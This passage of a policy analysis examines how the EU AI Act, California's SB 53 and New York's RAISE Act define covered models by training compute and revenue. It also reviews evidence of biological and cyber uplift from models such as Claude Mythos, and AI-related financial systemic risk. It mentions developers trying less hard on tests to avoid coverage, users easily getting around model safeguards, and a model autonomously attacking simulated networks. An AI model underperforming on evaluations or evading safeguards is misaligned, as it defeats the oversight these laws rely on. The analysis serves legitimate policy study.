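A developer can check the result against its hardware by multiplying the number of chips, the seconds they run, their peak speed and the share of that speed they achieve. Suppose the developer of the first model has 10,000 chips with a peak of 989 trillion operations per second, running at half that speed. Together they do about 4.9 × 10^18 operations per second, so the training would take about 56 days. If the developer's records show that the chips ran for 100 days, the first estimate probably left out some of the computation.

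The formula works best for "dense" language models, which use every parameter for every token. Many recent models are "mixtures of experts", which use only some of their parameters for each token. For example, a model might have a trillion parameters, use 50 billion of them for each token, and be trained on 20 trillion tokens. Counting all its parameters gives 1.2 × 10^26, which is above California's threshold. Counting only the active ones gives 6 × 10^24, which is below even the EU's threshold and much closer to the amount of computation the chips actually do.

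D also has to count tokens each time they are repeated in training. One of the models in the European Commission's examples had only 61 billion tokens of training text, but its developer trained it on them 164 times, so D is about 10 trillion.

The formula also leaves out some compute that the EU counts. If a developer uses a model to generate private training data, the compute used to generate it counts, including for discarded samples. Compute for safety testing doesn't count, nor does compute for failed experiments that only informed the engineers. The Commission accepts any method of estimating compute that the developer believes is accurate to within 30%.

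For the first model, a 30% error in either direction leaves the total between about 1.7 × 10^25 and 3.1 × 10^25, so the result under the EU threshold doesn't change. For the second model, the range is 8.4 × 10^25 to 1.56 × 10^26, which includes California's threshold of 10^26. SB 53 has no error margin and doesn't prescribe a way of estimating compute. A developer this close to the threshold would be wise to assume that the law covers it.

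### The EU: notifying and contesting

Under Article 51 of the AI Act, a model trained with more than 10^25 operations is presumed to be a systemic-risk model, so its provider must notify the Commission within two weeks after the model crosses that threshold or the provider learns that it will.

Companies reserve chips well in advance, so the guidelines call for an estimate before the main training run begins. The developer of the 200-billion-parameter model might have to notify the Commission months before the model exists. A company that plans to use 9 × 10^24 operations doesn't have to notify the Commission, but it has to keep counting, because later fine-tuning could take the model over the threshold.

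The provider can contest the classification in the same notification, but it bears the burden of proof. The most promising argument is that the model isn't among the most advanced. The European Commission looks at actual or forecast benchmark results and how far the model is above the threshold. Since some models now exceed 10^26, the developer of the first model might have a decent case if its scores are well behind the leaders', while the developer of the second would find that case much harder to make.

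Before rejecting the argument, the Commission has to send the provider a draft decision and hear its reply. The provider's duties continue in the meantime. If the provider wins, they end only on the day it learns of the decision, and Article 52 sets no deadline for that decision. If the facts change substantially, the provider has to notify the Commission again, and the Commission can reverse its decision.

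### The EU: designation

The Commission can also *designate* a model, on its own initiative or after an alert from the EU's scientific panel. Annex XIII of the Act lists the criteria it must consider. The first three in Mishcon de Reya's *Annex 13 Criteria for the Designation of General-Purpose AI models* are the number of parameters, the quality or size of the data, and the training compute. The others include test results, access to tools and the number of users. Under the annex, a model is presumed to have a high impact on the market because of its reach once it is available to at least 10,000 registered business users in the EU.

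The provider's duties begin when it learns of the designation. It can ask for a reassessment after six months, but only if it gives new reasons, according to the text in the Future of Life Institute's *Article 52*. The Commission must publish and update a list of the models in the category, while protecting trade secrets.

If a provider doesn't give the required notification, the Commission can designate its model and fine the company, and the duties date back to when the model first qualified.

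### The EU: changing someone else's model

Thousands of companies fine-tune models they didn't build, and the Commission doesn't want to treat them all as providers. Its guidelines set a rough threshold of one third of the original model's training compute. For the 200-billion-parameter model, that is

2.4 × 10^25 ÷ 3 = 8 × 10^24 operations.

A company would need to train the model on about 6.7 trillion more tokens to reach the threshold. Fine-tuning it on 10 billion tokens, already a large project, takes 1.2 × 10^22 operations, less than a five-hundredth of the threshold.

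A company that exceeds the threshold becomes the provider of the modified model. Because the original was a model with systemic risk, the modified model is presumed to be one too, and the company has to notify the Commission.

If the company can't find out or estimate how much compute the original model took, the threshold is instead a third of 10^25 operations, or about 3.3 × 10^24. Oddly, this means a company that adds 5 × 10^24 operations to the original model may become a provider only because the original developer kept its compute figure secret.

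For the 500-billion-parameter model, a third of the training compute is 4 × 10^25 operations. A company could modify the model using 3 × 10^25 operations without reaching the threshold, even though a new model trained from scratch with that much compute would require notification. The European Commission calls the one-third figure indicative and ultimately considers whether the change significantly affects the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk, so it could still treat this company as a provider.

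The original developer can't use the one-third rule for its own model. Under the draft guidelines, a developer's own fine-tuning could have created a new model, but Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025) notes that the final version treats all of a developer's later work on a model as part of that same model.

### What the Digital Omnibus changed

The 2026 Digital Omnibus did not change the classification rules. The amendments in the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) include none between Article 50 and Article 56, so Article 51, on classification, and Article 52, on notifying, contesting and designation, are unchanged. The European Commission's current text of Article 51 still has the 10^25 figure. The one-third rule comes from the guidelines, which the Omnibus doesn't amend.

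When the Commission proposed the Omnibus in November 2025, the technology lobby group CCIA complained that it missed a chance to raise an "outdated compute threshold" (Euronews, 2025). Without a new regulation, the Commission can still change the threshold or add others through a delegated act, a kind of secondary legislation.

### California and New York: compute and revenue

In both states, the compute that counts towards the 10^26-operation threshold includes the original training and any fine-tuning, reinforcement learning (training by reward) or other material changes the developer makes. The developer of the 200-billion-parameter model would have to use another 7.6 × 10^25 operations on it to reach the threshold, more than three times the amount used in the original training.

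The laws are less clear about a company that retrains someone else's frontier model. They count the original training towards the model's total, but a person is a frontier developer only if that person "has used, or intends to use" enough compute to pass the threshold. This naturally reads as requiring the company's own compute to exceed 10^26 operations. California's earlier bill, SB 1047, was more explicit. In one version analysed by the California State Assembly, fine-tuning a covered model with at least 3 × 10^25 operations created another covered model.

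A frontier developer is *large* if it and its affiliates together had more than $500 million in gross revenue in the previous calendar year. If the developer of the 500-billion-parameter model has $300 million in annual gross revenue and no affiliates, it is a frontier developer but not a large one. The text of SB 53 on AGORA divides the duties as follows.

| Duty under SB 53 | Does it apply to this developer? |
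|---|---|
| Publish a transparency report with basic facts, such as the model's release date, intended uses and restrictions | Yes |
| Report critical safety incidents | Yes |
| Make no materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk | Yes |
| Let safety staff report dangers without retaliation, and tell them their rights | Yes |
| Write, publish and follow a safety framework | No |
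| Add summaries of risk assessments to the transparency report | No |
| Send the state regular summaries of any assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use | No |
| Run an anonymous internal channel for employees' reports | No |

So this company can release a model above the threshold without publishing any assessment of whether the model could help someone build a weapon. The duties it does have are also hard to enforce, because SB 53's civil penalties apply only to large frontier developers. If the company failed to report an incident, it would break the law, but the attorney general couldn't seek a civil penalty.

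The answer changes if the company has a controlling owner that earned another $250 million, because the combined revenue is then $550 million and every duty in the table applies. New York's law makes the same distinction between developers. In the EU, the company's revenue does not affect whether its model belongs in the category.

### How many models exceed the thresholds

Brookings estimated that about five to eight companies were subject to SB 53, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Microsoft. The number of models is growing much faster than the number of companies is likely to grow.

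According to the research group Epoch AI, the first model above 10^26 was probably xAI's Grok-3, released in February 2025. The group projected about 30 such models by the start of 2027 and more than 200 by the start of 2030. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, a 2025 forecast, projects between 103 and 306 models above the EU's 10^25 threshold by the end of 2028.

Developers often don't publish their training compute, so outsiders have to estimate many of these figures. To find large models from lesser-known laboratories, Epoch AI looked for benchmark scores as high as those of the weaker models known to exceed 10^25. This method is sensible, but it could easily miss a large model with bad scores, so the resulting list is poor evidence that compute predicts capability.

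### How well compute tracks danger

There is better evidence for a link between compute and capability. *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues, 2020) found that language models get steadily better at predicting text as training compute increases. This holds for models designed and built in similar ways, but it doesn't establish at what point a model becomes useful to a terrorist.

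The link is much weaker between models of different ages. Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models*, estimated that the compute needed to reach a given level of performance halves about every eight months, though the true figure could be anywhere from 5 to 14. At that rate, a capability that took 10^26 operations at first would take

10^26 ÷ 2^3 ≈ 1.3 × 10^25

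two years later, and about 4 × 10^24 after three years. The same dangerous ability would drop out of California's law first and then below the EU's threshold.

Falling prices cause a similar problem for thresholds set in dollars. As first passed, New York's RAISE Act covered a model trained with more than 10^26 operations only if the compute cost more than $100 million, according to Hunton's *New York Passes the Responsible AI Safety and Education Act* (2025). Distilled models had a separate test. On the chips described earlier, training the 500-billion-parameter model takes about 67 million chip-hours. At $2 an hour, that costs $135 million and the model is covered, but if the price falls to $1.40, the same model costs $94 million to train and is no longer covered.

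*Distillation* is a more direct way around a compute threshold. A developer trains a small "student" model on the output of a large "parent", and the student gains much of the parent's ability. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek did this with its R1 model as the parent and about 800,000 training examples. One student with 32 billion parameters beat OpenAI's o1-mini on several benchmarks.

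Under the EU guidelines, the compute for training the parent doesn't count towards the student's total. Suppose the 500-billion-parameter model writes 2 trillion tokens of private training data for a student with 30 billion parameters. Writing takes only the two operations per parameter for prediction, so the total is

writing: 2 × (5 × 10^11) × (2 × 10^12) = 2 × 10^24;

training: 6 × (3 × 10^10) × (2 × 10^12) = 3.6 × 10^23;

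total: about 2.4 × 10^24.

The student model is below a quarter of the EU compute threshold, although the model it was distilled from is at twelve times the threshold. New York's original bill covered distilled versions of frontier models if their compute cost more than $5 million, but the 2026 amendments removed that category. Removing it was probably a mistake, since distillation is now routine.

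Training compute also excludes the computation a model does after release. Since OpenAI's o1 in September 2024, leading models have written out long chains of reasoning before they answer, and they generally do better on hard problems when given more time. If the 200-billion-parameter model writes a million tokens while looking for a flaw in a bank's software, it uses about 4 × 10^17 operations. A thousand copies working together use a thousand times as much. This computation doesn't count towards either threshold, though it could determine whether an attack on the bank succeeds.

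Finally, the same amount of compute can indicate different levels of risk in different fields. Specialised biology models such as ESM3 may be dangerous with far less compute than general-purpose models, and Biden's order gave them a lower reporting threshold. The EU and the two states have no separate threshold for biology models.

### The dispute over compute thresholds

Two papers from 2024 set out the main positions. In *Training Compute Thresholds*, Lennart Heim and Leonie Koessler defended compute as a first filter because it correlates with capability and risk, developers can measure it before a model exists, and outsiders can verify it. Very large training runs are also expensive, so a high threshold spares small companies and universities. But Heim and Koessler thought officials should use compute only to choose which models to examine. The safeguards a model needs should depend on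 test results.

Sara Hooker, who then led the research lab of the AI company Cohere, argued in *On the Limits of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* that the thresholds in US and EU policy were shortsighted and likely to fail. In her view the relationship between compute and risk is too uncertain, and changes too quickly, for a fixed number to capture it. She pointed to small models that outperform much bigger, older ones. Meta's Llama 3 with 8 billion parameters did better than Falcon 180B, released the year before, on about a fifth of the compute:

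Falcon 180B: 6 × (1.8 × 10^11) × (3.5 × 10^12) ≈ 3.8 × 10^24;

Llama 3 8B: 6 × (8 × 10^9) × (1.5 × 10^13) ≈ 7.2 × 10^23.

Hooker recommended thresholds that move with the technology, and an index that combines compute with other measures of risk.

Later evidence mostly supports her criticism of fixed thresholds. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* found that a fixed threshold captures more new models each year than the year before. A threshold set at a tenth of the compute used in the largest training run to date would capture a fairly steady 14 to 16 new models a year.

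Heim and Koessler are still right that compute can serve as a first filter. A company can calculate compute before training starts, when it can only forecast how the model will do on tests, and some mistakes are acceptable if someone checks the filter's results. Their case is stronger in the EU, where a provider can contest the classification and officials can designate models the threshold missed. California has neither procedure, so its threshold is the only test of which models are covered rather than a first filter, and Hooker's objections apply to it fully.

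Both sides can agree that the thresholds need updating but disagree about whether to raise or lower them, depending on which models the law is meant to cover. CCIA wants the threshold to rise as training runs get bigger, which makes sense if the law is meant to cover only the most advanced models. But training a model that could help kill 50 people takes less compute every year, so a law meant to cover all such models should lower its threshold over time.

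The EU's definition is relative, so raising its threshold would at least be consistent with it. California defines catastrophic risk by an absolute amount of harm, but selects models by their closeness to the frontier. Its legislature acknowledged in SB 53 that models from smaller companies or behind the frontier "may pose significant catastrophic risk" in future and might need another law.

### Capability tests, revenue and designation

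*Capability tests* are the most obvious alternative, because they measure the danger much more directly. A rule based on them would cover a distilled model that is good at hacking and exclude a huge one that isn't. Trump's 2026 order takes this approach, with a classified threshold for cyber capability.

If coverage depends on test results, a developer wouldn't know whether the law applied until it had already spent the money to build the model. A model can also be dangerous inside the company before anyone releases it. Test results depend on how hard the testers try, and a developer that would prefer not to be covered has little reason to try hard, so someone else would have to run the tests or check them. That is feasible for a few dozen models but probably not for every model on the internet, which is a good reason to keep a compute threshold for deciding which ones to test.

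A *revenue* threshold identifies companies that can afford lawyers, auditors and safety teams, and officials can check it against a company's accounts. Lawmakers raised SB 53's threshold to $500 million while the bill was in the legislature, partly to answer opponents, according to the California State Assembly. New York adopted the same figure in 2026, replacing its test based on compute spending.

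But revenue is a poor guide to danger. A start-up could raise $5 billion, train one of the world's most capable models and, because it has no sales, be exempt from the framework and risk assessments that matter most. New York's old spending test would have handled the start-up better, despite its trouble with falling prices. The revenue test also lags by up to a year. A company whose revenue jumps from $400 million in 2026 to $5 billion in 2027 doesn't become a large developer until January 2028.

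*Designation* lets officials consider facts that no single number includes, such as a model's reach, or how many people rely on it. Röttger, Hovy and colleagues (2025) considered reach in *General-Purpose AI Model Reach as a Criterion for Systemic Risk*, a study for the Commission's research centre. Recital 111 would also allow the number of users to form part of a general threshold (text from Mishcon de Reya). Reach is useful evidence of how far a flaw in a model could spread, but it is little help in assessing the risk that a single user builds a weapon.

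Designation depends on officials noticing a model and gathering evidence, and the duties start only afterwards. For a model whose weights anyone can download, that may be too late. Designation works better as a supplement for unusual cases than as the main test.

The California Department of Technology must send the legislature its first recommendations on the definitions of "frontier model", "frontier developer" and "large frontier developer" by January 1, 2027. Under the law, it should prefer definitions that are simple, that outsiders can verify, and that developers can apply before training. Those criteria favour keeping compute as the measure, but the department could still recommend adding distilled models or letting an agency designate exceptions.

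## Showing that a model poses a risk to public health or national security

A model's training compute can bring it under a law, but it can't show that the model could help someone kill 50 people. To assess that risk, developers and government testers measure abilities that someone would need to cause such a disaster, then judge how much closer the model brings it. They rely on this indirect evidence because they can't release a pathogen and count the victims, and because a "serious risk to security", the phrase in Biden's order, has no unit of measurement.

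### From legal words to capability thresholds

A *capability threshold* describes a model ability that the developer considers dangerous enough to need extra precautions. Anthropic sets its thresholds in a Responsible Scaling Policy, which Anthropic (2026) calls voluntary, and in a separate framework for complying with California's SB 53 and the EU's Code of Practice. Anthropic's decision that a model hasn't crossed a threshold is therefore also part of its case that it is obeying the law.

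A system card is a report on a model's tests that a developer publishes when it releases the model. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, a single model with stricter safeguards in the Fable version, defines two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons:

- *CB-1* covers known kinds of weapon. The model can significantly help people with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make or obtain one and use it, with serious potential for catastrophic damage.
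- *CB-2* covers new kinds of weapon. The model can replace the scarce experts whose absence is now the main obstacle, so a well-resourced team would no longer have to recruit one of a few world-leading specialists.

Getting from "more than 50 people" to a threshold like CB-1 takes several decisions, because a pass mark can't be derived from a number of deaths. Someone has to imagine an attacker, work out which step would normally defeat that person, find a safe test that resembles the step, and choose the mark. For CB-1, Anthropic sensibly considers a score notable if it exceeds 0.80 on two long virology design tasks, or reaches the experts' average of 0.221 on a multiple-choice virology test.

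The wording of a threshold can change too. According to ConductAtlas' *RSP v3.3 CB-2 Threshold Clarification*, CB-2 used to concern help for "moderately resourced expert-backed teams". The new wording, which Anthropic described as a clarification, looks harder to meet, since a model could save such a team months of work without replacing a world-leading specialist.

Even a numerical threshold can be disputed. Anthropic has a threshold for AI that dramatically speeds up research in fields that affect the global balance of power, including AI itself. It looks for a sustained doubling of the pace of research that is attributable to AI. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, Mowshowitz (2026) cites an estimate from METR, an organisation that tests AI models, that AI was speeding up such research inside Anthropic by a factor of about 1.9, and possibly as much as 3. He objects to the company's decision in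 November that its newest model had not crossed the threshold.

### A laboratory trial with 153 novices

The most direct way to test whether a model helps beginners with dangerous biology is to give it to some of them and not to others. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) ran the largest public trial of this kind, reported in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*. They recruited 153 people with at most two weeks of relevant laboratory experience and randomly gave 77 access to AI models and the internet, and the other 76 access to the internet alone. The second group's devices blocked AI tools, including AI summaries in search engines.

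The participants worked in a laboratory in Cambridge, Massachusetts, for 39 four-hour sessions between June and August 2025. Everyone got safety training and a four-hour course on using AI models, but no help with the biology. The models came from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, and ran without the safety classifiers that normally block dangerous exchanges.

The five tasks together resembled building a virus from its genetic sequence, but used a harmless virus. The main outcome, which the researchers registered in advance, was completing the three core tasks: growing human cells, assembling DNA and producing the virus. The staff who graded the samples didn't know which group each sample came from.

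| Outcome | AI and internet | Internet only | P value |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three core tasks | 4 of 77 (5.2%) | 5 of 76 (6.6%) | 0.759 |
| Growing cells | 68.8% | 55.3% | 0.059 |
| Growing cells, among people who attended at least 35 sessions | 51 of 64 (79.7%) | 40 of 64 (62.5%) | 0.025 |

The P value is the probability of a result at least this favourable to the AI group if the models made no difference. By the usual standard of 0.05, only the result in the last row is significant. It is weaker evidence than it looks, because it excludes people who dropped out or missed too many sessions, and because the researchers compared several tasks.

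Other results suggested that AI helped modestly. The AI group was ahead at 21 of the 22 steps that the researchers tracked within the tasks, and succeeded at growing cells about six days sooner. Because so few people finished, Hong and colleagues also ran an unplanned analysis that pooled the tasks. They estimated that AI made success at a typical task 1.42 times as likely, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62, so AI may have reduced the chance of success by about a quarter or more than doubled it.

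The low completion rates are the trial's main weakness. The researchers had planned for 18.8% of the internet group and 40.4% of the AI group to finish the core tasks. At the rates they saw, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success and a 73% chance of detecting a tripling. The lack of a significant difference between the groups therefore doesn't rule out a real one.

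Results were very different for tasks done on a computer. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) gave 57 novices written and programming problems in biology, some of which took up to 13 hours. Novices with AI models were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet (95% interval 2.63 to 6.87). They also outscored experts on three of the four problem sets that had expert scores for comparison.

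The two studies used some of the same models, so the hands-on nature of laboratory work probably explains much of the gap. A chatbot can explain how to keep cells free of contamination, but a beginner still has to do it by hand. Both groups in Hong's trial named YouTube as their most helpful resource, ahead of any single AI model.

### Anthropic's findings in 2026

Anthropic treats Mythos 5.1 as having reached CB-1 but not CB-2, the same conclusion it reached for its earlier Claude Opus 5. Its reasoning about CB-1 is of a different kind from its reasoning about CB-2.

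Mythos 5.1's CB-1 classification is mostly a precaution. The system card's summary states that the model has CB-1 capabilities, but the detailed discussion says this is "difficult to say with full confidence" and that the results suggest the model "may" cross the threshold. The model scored 0.81 and 0.87 on the virology design tasks and 0.58 on the multiple-choice test, all above the scores Anthropic had set for them. But in a test of designing DNA that would evade screening by DNA synthesis companies, it met every criterion for only one of ten pathogens.

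Beating the average expert on the multiple-choice test is poor evidence that a model can get a beginner through the laboratory work. METR (2026) notes that OpenAI's o3 outperformed 94% of virology experts on troubleshooting questions in their own specialties, and Zhang and colleagues identify this test as the one Anthropic uses. Yet access to o3 made no clear difference to whether participants in Hong's trial finished the laboratory work.

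For CB-2, Anthropic relied more on human experts, who tried to develop catastrophic scenarios with the model and rated its help from 0 (nothing beyond textbooks or a simple web search) to 4 (insights comparable to those of a world-leading expert). The biologists' median rating was 2. Two chemists considered the model comparable to a knowledgeable expert, while a third gave it 0. The reviewers found that the model rarely produced new ideas, made large numerical errors, and gave overly optimistic plans until someone challenged it. Anthropic concluded that a team would still need its own specialist to catch the mistakes.

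One exercise points somewhat the other way. Five teams, each pairing biologists with experts in using AI, had 16 hours to plan a defence against an engineered crop disease. The two teams that included specialists in plant disease scored slightly higher, but the graders couldn't reliably tell their work from that of the three generalist teams, and the best generalist team beat one of the specialist teams on every measure. Anthropic accepts that the generalists largely overcame their lack of expertise in this scenario. But the specialists were not necessarily world-leading, and the exercise tested written plans, not the ability to build a working weapon.

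In November, Anthropic again decided that its next model, Mythos 5.2, had not crossed the CB-2 threshold. Mowshowitz agrees, but complains that such decisions are "a function of vibes" and asks what score would have changed the answer. He quotes results from another exercise, in which no team's report had ever scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility. Graders estimated that reproducing the teams' work without the model would have taken 15 working days, up from 8.4 for the earlier Opus 5.5.

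His complaint is fair, since outsiders can't check a threshold if no result would clearly cross it. A fixed pass mark would be easier to check but could be badly wrong, as the virology test shows. Anthropic could at least describe in advance a combination of results that would make it change its mind.

### Why the trial doesn't settle the matter for later models

Participants in Hong's trial, which ended on August 22, 2025, did most of their work with models such as o3, Gemini 2.5 and Claude Opus 4. GPT-5 arrived only two weeks before the end. The models often suggested the wrong DNA sequences and materials, which held participants back in assembling DNA. By September 2026, Mythos 5.1 matched the best human participants in a test of modelling and designing RNA sequences. That is a different skill, but the result suggests that sequence errors may now be less of an obstacle.

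People may also get better at using the models. About 40% of the AI group in the trial never uploaded an image for a model to examine. In the study by Zhang and colleagues, models working alone often outscored novices using them, so the novices were getting less out of the models than they could have. A more practised user might benefit more from the same model. CB-1 also concerns people with some technical background, while many participants in Hong's trial had none in biology.

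Other features of the trial probably made the work easier than it would be for an attacker. The participants worked on simplified tasks in a fully equipped laboratory, used models with fewer safeguards, and didn't have to obtain dangerous materials. So even if a newer model helped participants more in the same trial, an attacker using it could still be stopped by something the trial left out.

Repeating the trial with current models would be the best way to find out, but it would take months. The laboratory work took eight weeks, and the paper appeared six months after that. Anthropic released Fable 5.1 and Fable 5.2 only ten weeks apart. If officials had to wait for a randomized trial before calling a model dangerous, a newer model would nearly always have been released by then.

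### Cyber capability: finding flaws and exploiting them

Hacking is easier to test, because a model can attack a simulated network without hurting anyone. Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on April 7, 2026, and gave it to selected organisations through a programme called Project Glasswing so they could secure their software. According to CSIS's *Beyond Autonomous Attacks*, the model had found and exploited previously unknown flaws in every major operating system and web browser.

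An attacker must both find a flaw in software and exploit it, which means working out how to use the flaw to do something the owner never allowed, such as running the attacker's own code. The evidence for a sudden improvement is much stronger for exploiting flaws than for finding them.

Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) combined about fifteen benchmarks, most of which measure exploitation, into one index. Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the index's trend since early 2025 (90% interval of 3 to 13 months), and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead (1 to 5 months).

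At 21 notable organisations, the number of serious vulnerabilities on public record was 142% above the 2025 baseline in April and 262% above it in May. Some of this increase may be due to extra searching, because Project Glasswing offered up to $100 million in credits for using the model, and people who search much harder will find more flaws even with an older tool.

Mythos Preview found one minor flaw in curl, heavily audited software for transferring data, and raised four false alarms. The maintainers had reportedly already used several AI scanners on it. Mozilla, however, rated the model on par with elite security researchers. Epoch AI concluded that earlier models were already very good at finding flaws, and that Mythos Preview's advantage may be that it raises fewer false alarms and better judges which flaws matter.

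Real attacks involve many steps in a row, so Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) built a simulated company network called The Last Ones. An attack on it has 32 steps, from scouting the network to taking it over, which AISI estimated would take a human 20 hours. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports that Mythos Preview took over the whole network in 3 of 10 attempts, which no model had done before. It completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6. It also solved 73% of expert-level hacking puzzles, which no model could solve before April 2025.

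The model did not complete Cooling Tower, a simulation involving technology that runs industrial equipment. A month later, *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests* (Shah, 2026) reported that a newer version had completed it in 3 of 10 attempts and The Last Ones in 6 of 10, up from 3. With so few attempts, a gap as large as the one on The Last Ones would appear by chance more than a third of the time even if the two versions were equally good.

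Epoch AI explains that some early comparisons used a weaker internal version of Mythos Preview, while Project Glasswing's members received a stronger one. An official who relied on the early results would have underestimated the model that people were using.

AISI's networks had no defenders trying to stop the attack, and the model faced no penalty for setting off alarms. The institute concluded that Mythos Preview could attack at least small, weakly defended company networks once someone had given it access, but couldn't say whether the model would succeed against good defences. The institute also expected the model to do better with more computation than the 100 million tokens allowed per attempt.

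*Mythos and the Evolving Cyber Landscape*, from the policy institute IAPS, urges policymakers to treat the model as a national security risk. How much results like AISI's prove depends on the law. They would provide most of the evidence needed under Trump's 2026 order, whose only criterion is hacking ability. In California, someone would also have to connect the attack to casualties or property damage above the state's thresholds. AISI's staff also told the model to attack, which a court might consider meaningful human oversight even though the model carried out the steps by itself.

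### What "materially contribute" and "reasonably foreseeable" demand as proof

California and New York require a frontier developer's activity to "materially contribute" to the harm, and the EU's definition includes harms that are "reasonably foreseeable". None of these laws explains how to prove either. The most natural way to show a contribution is to compare what people can do with the model and without it:

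contribution = probability of the harm with the model − probability of the harm without it.

By this measure, a model can make a large contribution while often being wrong.

"Without it" means different things in different jurisdictions. California and New York exclude public information, so their comparison is with someone who has the internet but no AI. The control group in Hong's trial had almost exactly that. On Hacker and colleagues' reading, the EU compares the most advanced models with less advanced ones, so the trial would need a third group using an older model. AISI's comparison of Mythos Preview with Opus 4.6 is more useful in the EU than in California, where the relevant comparison is with a criminal using ordinary hacking tools.

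Suppose 100 beginners attempt the three core tasks. At the internet group's rate, 6.6 of them would succeed. Hong and colleagues' pooled analysis put the effect of AI on completing all three tasks at 1.32, with a 95% interval from 0.69 to 2.35:

6.6 × 1.32 ≈ 8.7 successes,

or about two more than without AI. The interval runs from about 4.6 successes to 15.5, so AI might have prevented two or added nine.

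Whether two more successes are "material" depends on what each could lead to. They might matter enormously if the virus could start an epidemic, but not if it is harmless. The trial can't measure what would follow from a success. The Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* reports one attempt to estimate it, in which forecasters associated a fivefold effect in a future trial with a doubled likelihood of a human-caused outbreak. That estimate is an informed guess, and in a survey that accompanied Hong's trial, experts and forecasters had expected 27% of the AI group to finish the core tasks, about five times the actual figure.

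After a real attack, investigators would have to show what the model contributed in that case, and its average effect across many people is weak evidence of that. If AI raises the number of successes from 100 to 132, only 32 of the 132 successful people, or about 24%, needed it, so any one of them would probably have succeeded without it. The person's chat logs would be better evidence, especially if they showed the model correcting a mistake that had stopped the work. A court might also accept that the model's help was material even if the attacker could have succeeded without it.

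Foreseeability depends on what a developer could have known beforehand. A company that has published a finding that its model may help people make biological weapons can hardly argue later that the risk was unforeseeable. It could still argue that the risk was small, because a capability is only part of a risk. Anthropic considers the remaining catastrophic risk from CB-1 capabilities "low, but still not negligible" given its safeguards. Those safeguards also need testing. In the study by Zhang and colleagues, 89.6% of participants reported little difficulty getting around the safeguards on mid-2025 models.

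This could tempt a developer to test less, so that it has fewer awkward results to explain. But claiming ignorance would be risky, because once AISI has published what one model can do to a company network, the developer of a similar model has good reason to expect the same of its own.

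## Risk to the economy and the financial system

A model could damage the economy by failing on a day when many banks need it, even if it never helps anyone build a weapon or break into a computer. If the failure spread from bank to bank, it would be systemic in the older, financial sense.

### Systemic risk in US financial law

Systemic risk in the financial sense comes from connections between firms. If one bank can't pay another, the second may be unable to pay its own creditors, and lenders who can't tell which bank is next may stop lending to all of them. Shops and factories that never dealt with the first bank then lose their credit. A huge loss that stays inside one company isn't systemic, but a much smaller one can be if many other firms depend on the company that suffers it.

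After the 2008 financial crisis, Congress passed the Dodd-Frank Act, which created the Financial Stability Oversight Council. The Treasury Secretary chairs it, and most of its other nine voting members run financial regulators. The Council must identify risks to US financial stability, including those from outside finance. In the Council's *2025 Annual Report* (2025), Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent points out that the Act never defines "financial stability".

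Unlike the EU, which designates models, the Council designates companies. It can put a "nonbank financial company", such as an insurer, under Federal Reserve supervision. When all ten members are in office, seven must agree, including the Treasury Secretary, that the company's financial distress, or the nature, size or interconnectedness of its activities, could threaten US financial stability.

In March 2026 the Council proposed a stricter reading of that test, in guidance published in the Federal Register (2026). The threat would have to be serious enough to "inflict severe damage on the broader U.S. economy". The 2023 reading required only that events could "substantially impair" the financial system's ability to support economic activity. The Council would also try to deal with risky activities across the industry before singling out a company. The U.S. Treasury (2026) reported in July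 that the Council was still working on the final text.

Under either reading, the Council almost certainly can't designate an AI developer. A company qualifies only if at least 85% of its revenue or assets comes from financial activities, according to Justia's *2020 US Code* (2020). A developer that earned 30% of its revenue by selling models to banks would be far below that threshold even if all those sales counted as financial activity, which is doubtful. The Council can still recommend action to other regulators, and federal banking regulators examine some of the companies that supply banks.

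### How AI could cause a financial crisis

The Council first named AI as a risk in December 2023 (Insurance Journal, 2023). It was more optimistic in its 2025 report, which has a chapter on "harnessing" AI to promote stability and discusses a new working group that looks for useful applications as well as risks. Other authorities have described the dangers in more detail.

One danger is that many firms depend on a few suppliers. The Financial Stability Board (2025), which coordinates financial regulators internationally, advised authorities to look at how much firms need an AI service, how few companies provide it, and how easily firms could replace it. These dependencies can be hard to see, since two banks might buy fraud checks from different software companies without knowing that both products run on the same model.

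A supplier can cause trouble without going bankrupt. In the July 2026 *Financial Stability Report*, the Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee warned that a security flaw or break-in at a shared supplier could disrupt many firms at once, as could the supplier's own decision to shut down as a precaution.

Models might also make many firms behave alike. Suppose ten funds each hold $2 billion of a bond, and buyers normally take about $1 billion a day. If one fund sells, the market can absorb the sale in two days. If all ten use similar models and sell their $20 billion together, the price collapses, which may trigger the models to sell more. Insurance Journal's *Bank of England Says it Is Testing AI Risks to Financial System* (2026) reported in April that the Bank's tests would focus on this kind of "herding".

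The danger is still mostly in the future. The Bank of England found that trading firms use more autonomous forms of AI mainly for research, coding and surveillance, and seldom let them trade by themselves. The Bank is working on Project Logos, a simulated market where language models manage portfolios, to see how the models behave together.

Faster trading could make herding worse. In its *Global Financial Stability Report, October 2024*, the IMF expected AI to improve risk management and make assets easier to trade, but also to make markets faster and more volatile under stress. Officials would then have less time to intervene.

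The authorities currently worry most about cyberattacks on shared systems. The Council noted in December 2025 that no cyber incident had yet caused a significant systemic event in US finance. Six months later, the IMF note *Artificial Intelligence and Cybersecurity in the Financial Sector* (Adrian, Gaidosch and colleagues, 2026) warned that AI was accelerating the discovery of software flaws and that attacks could outpace any human response.

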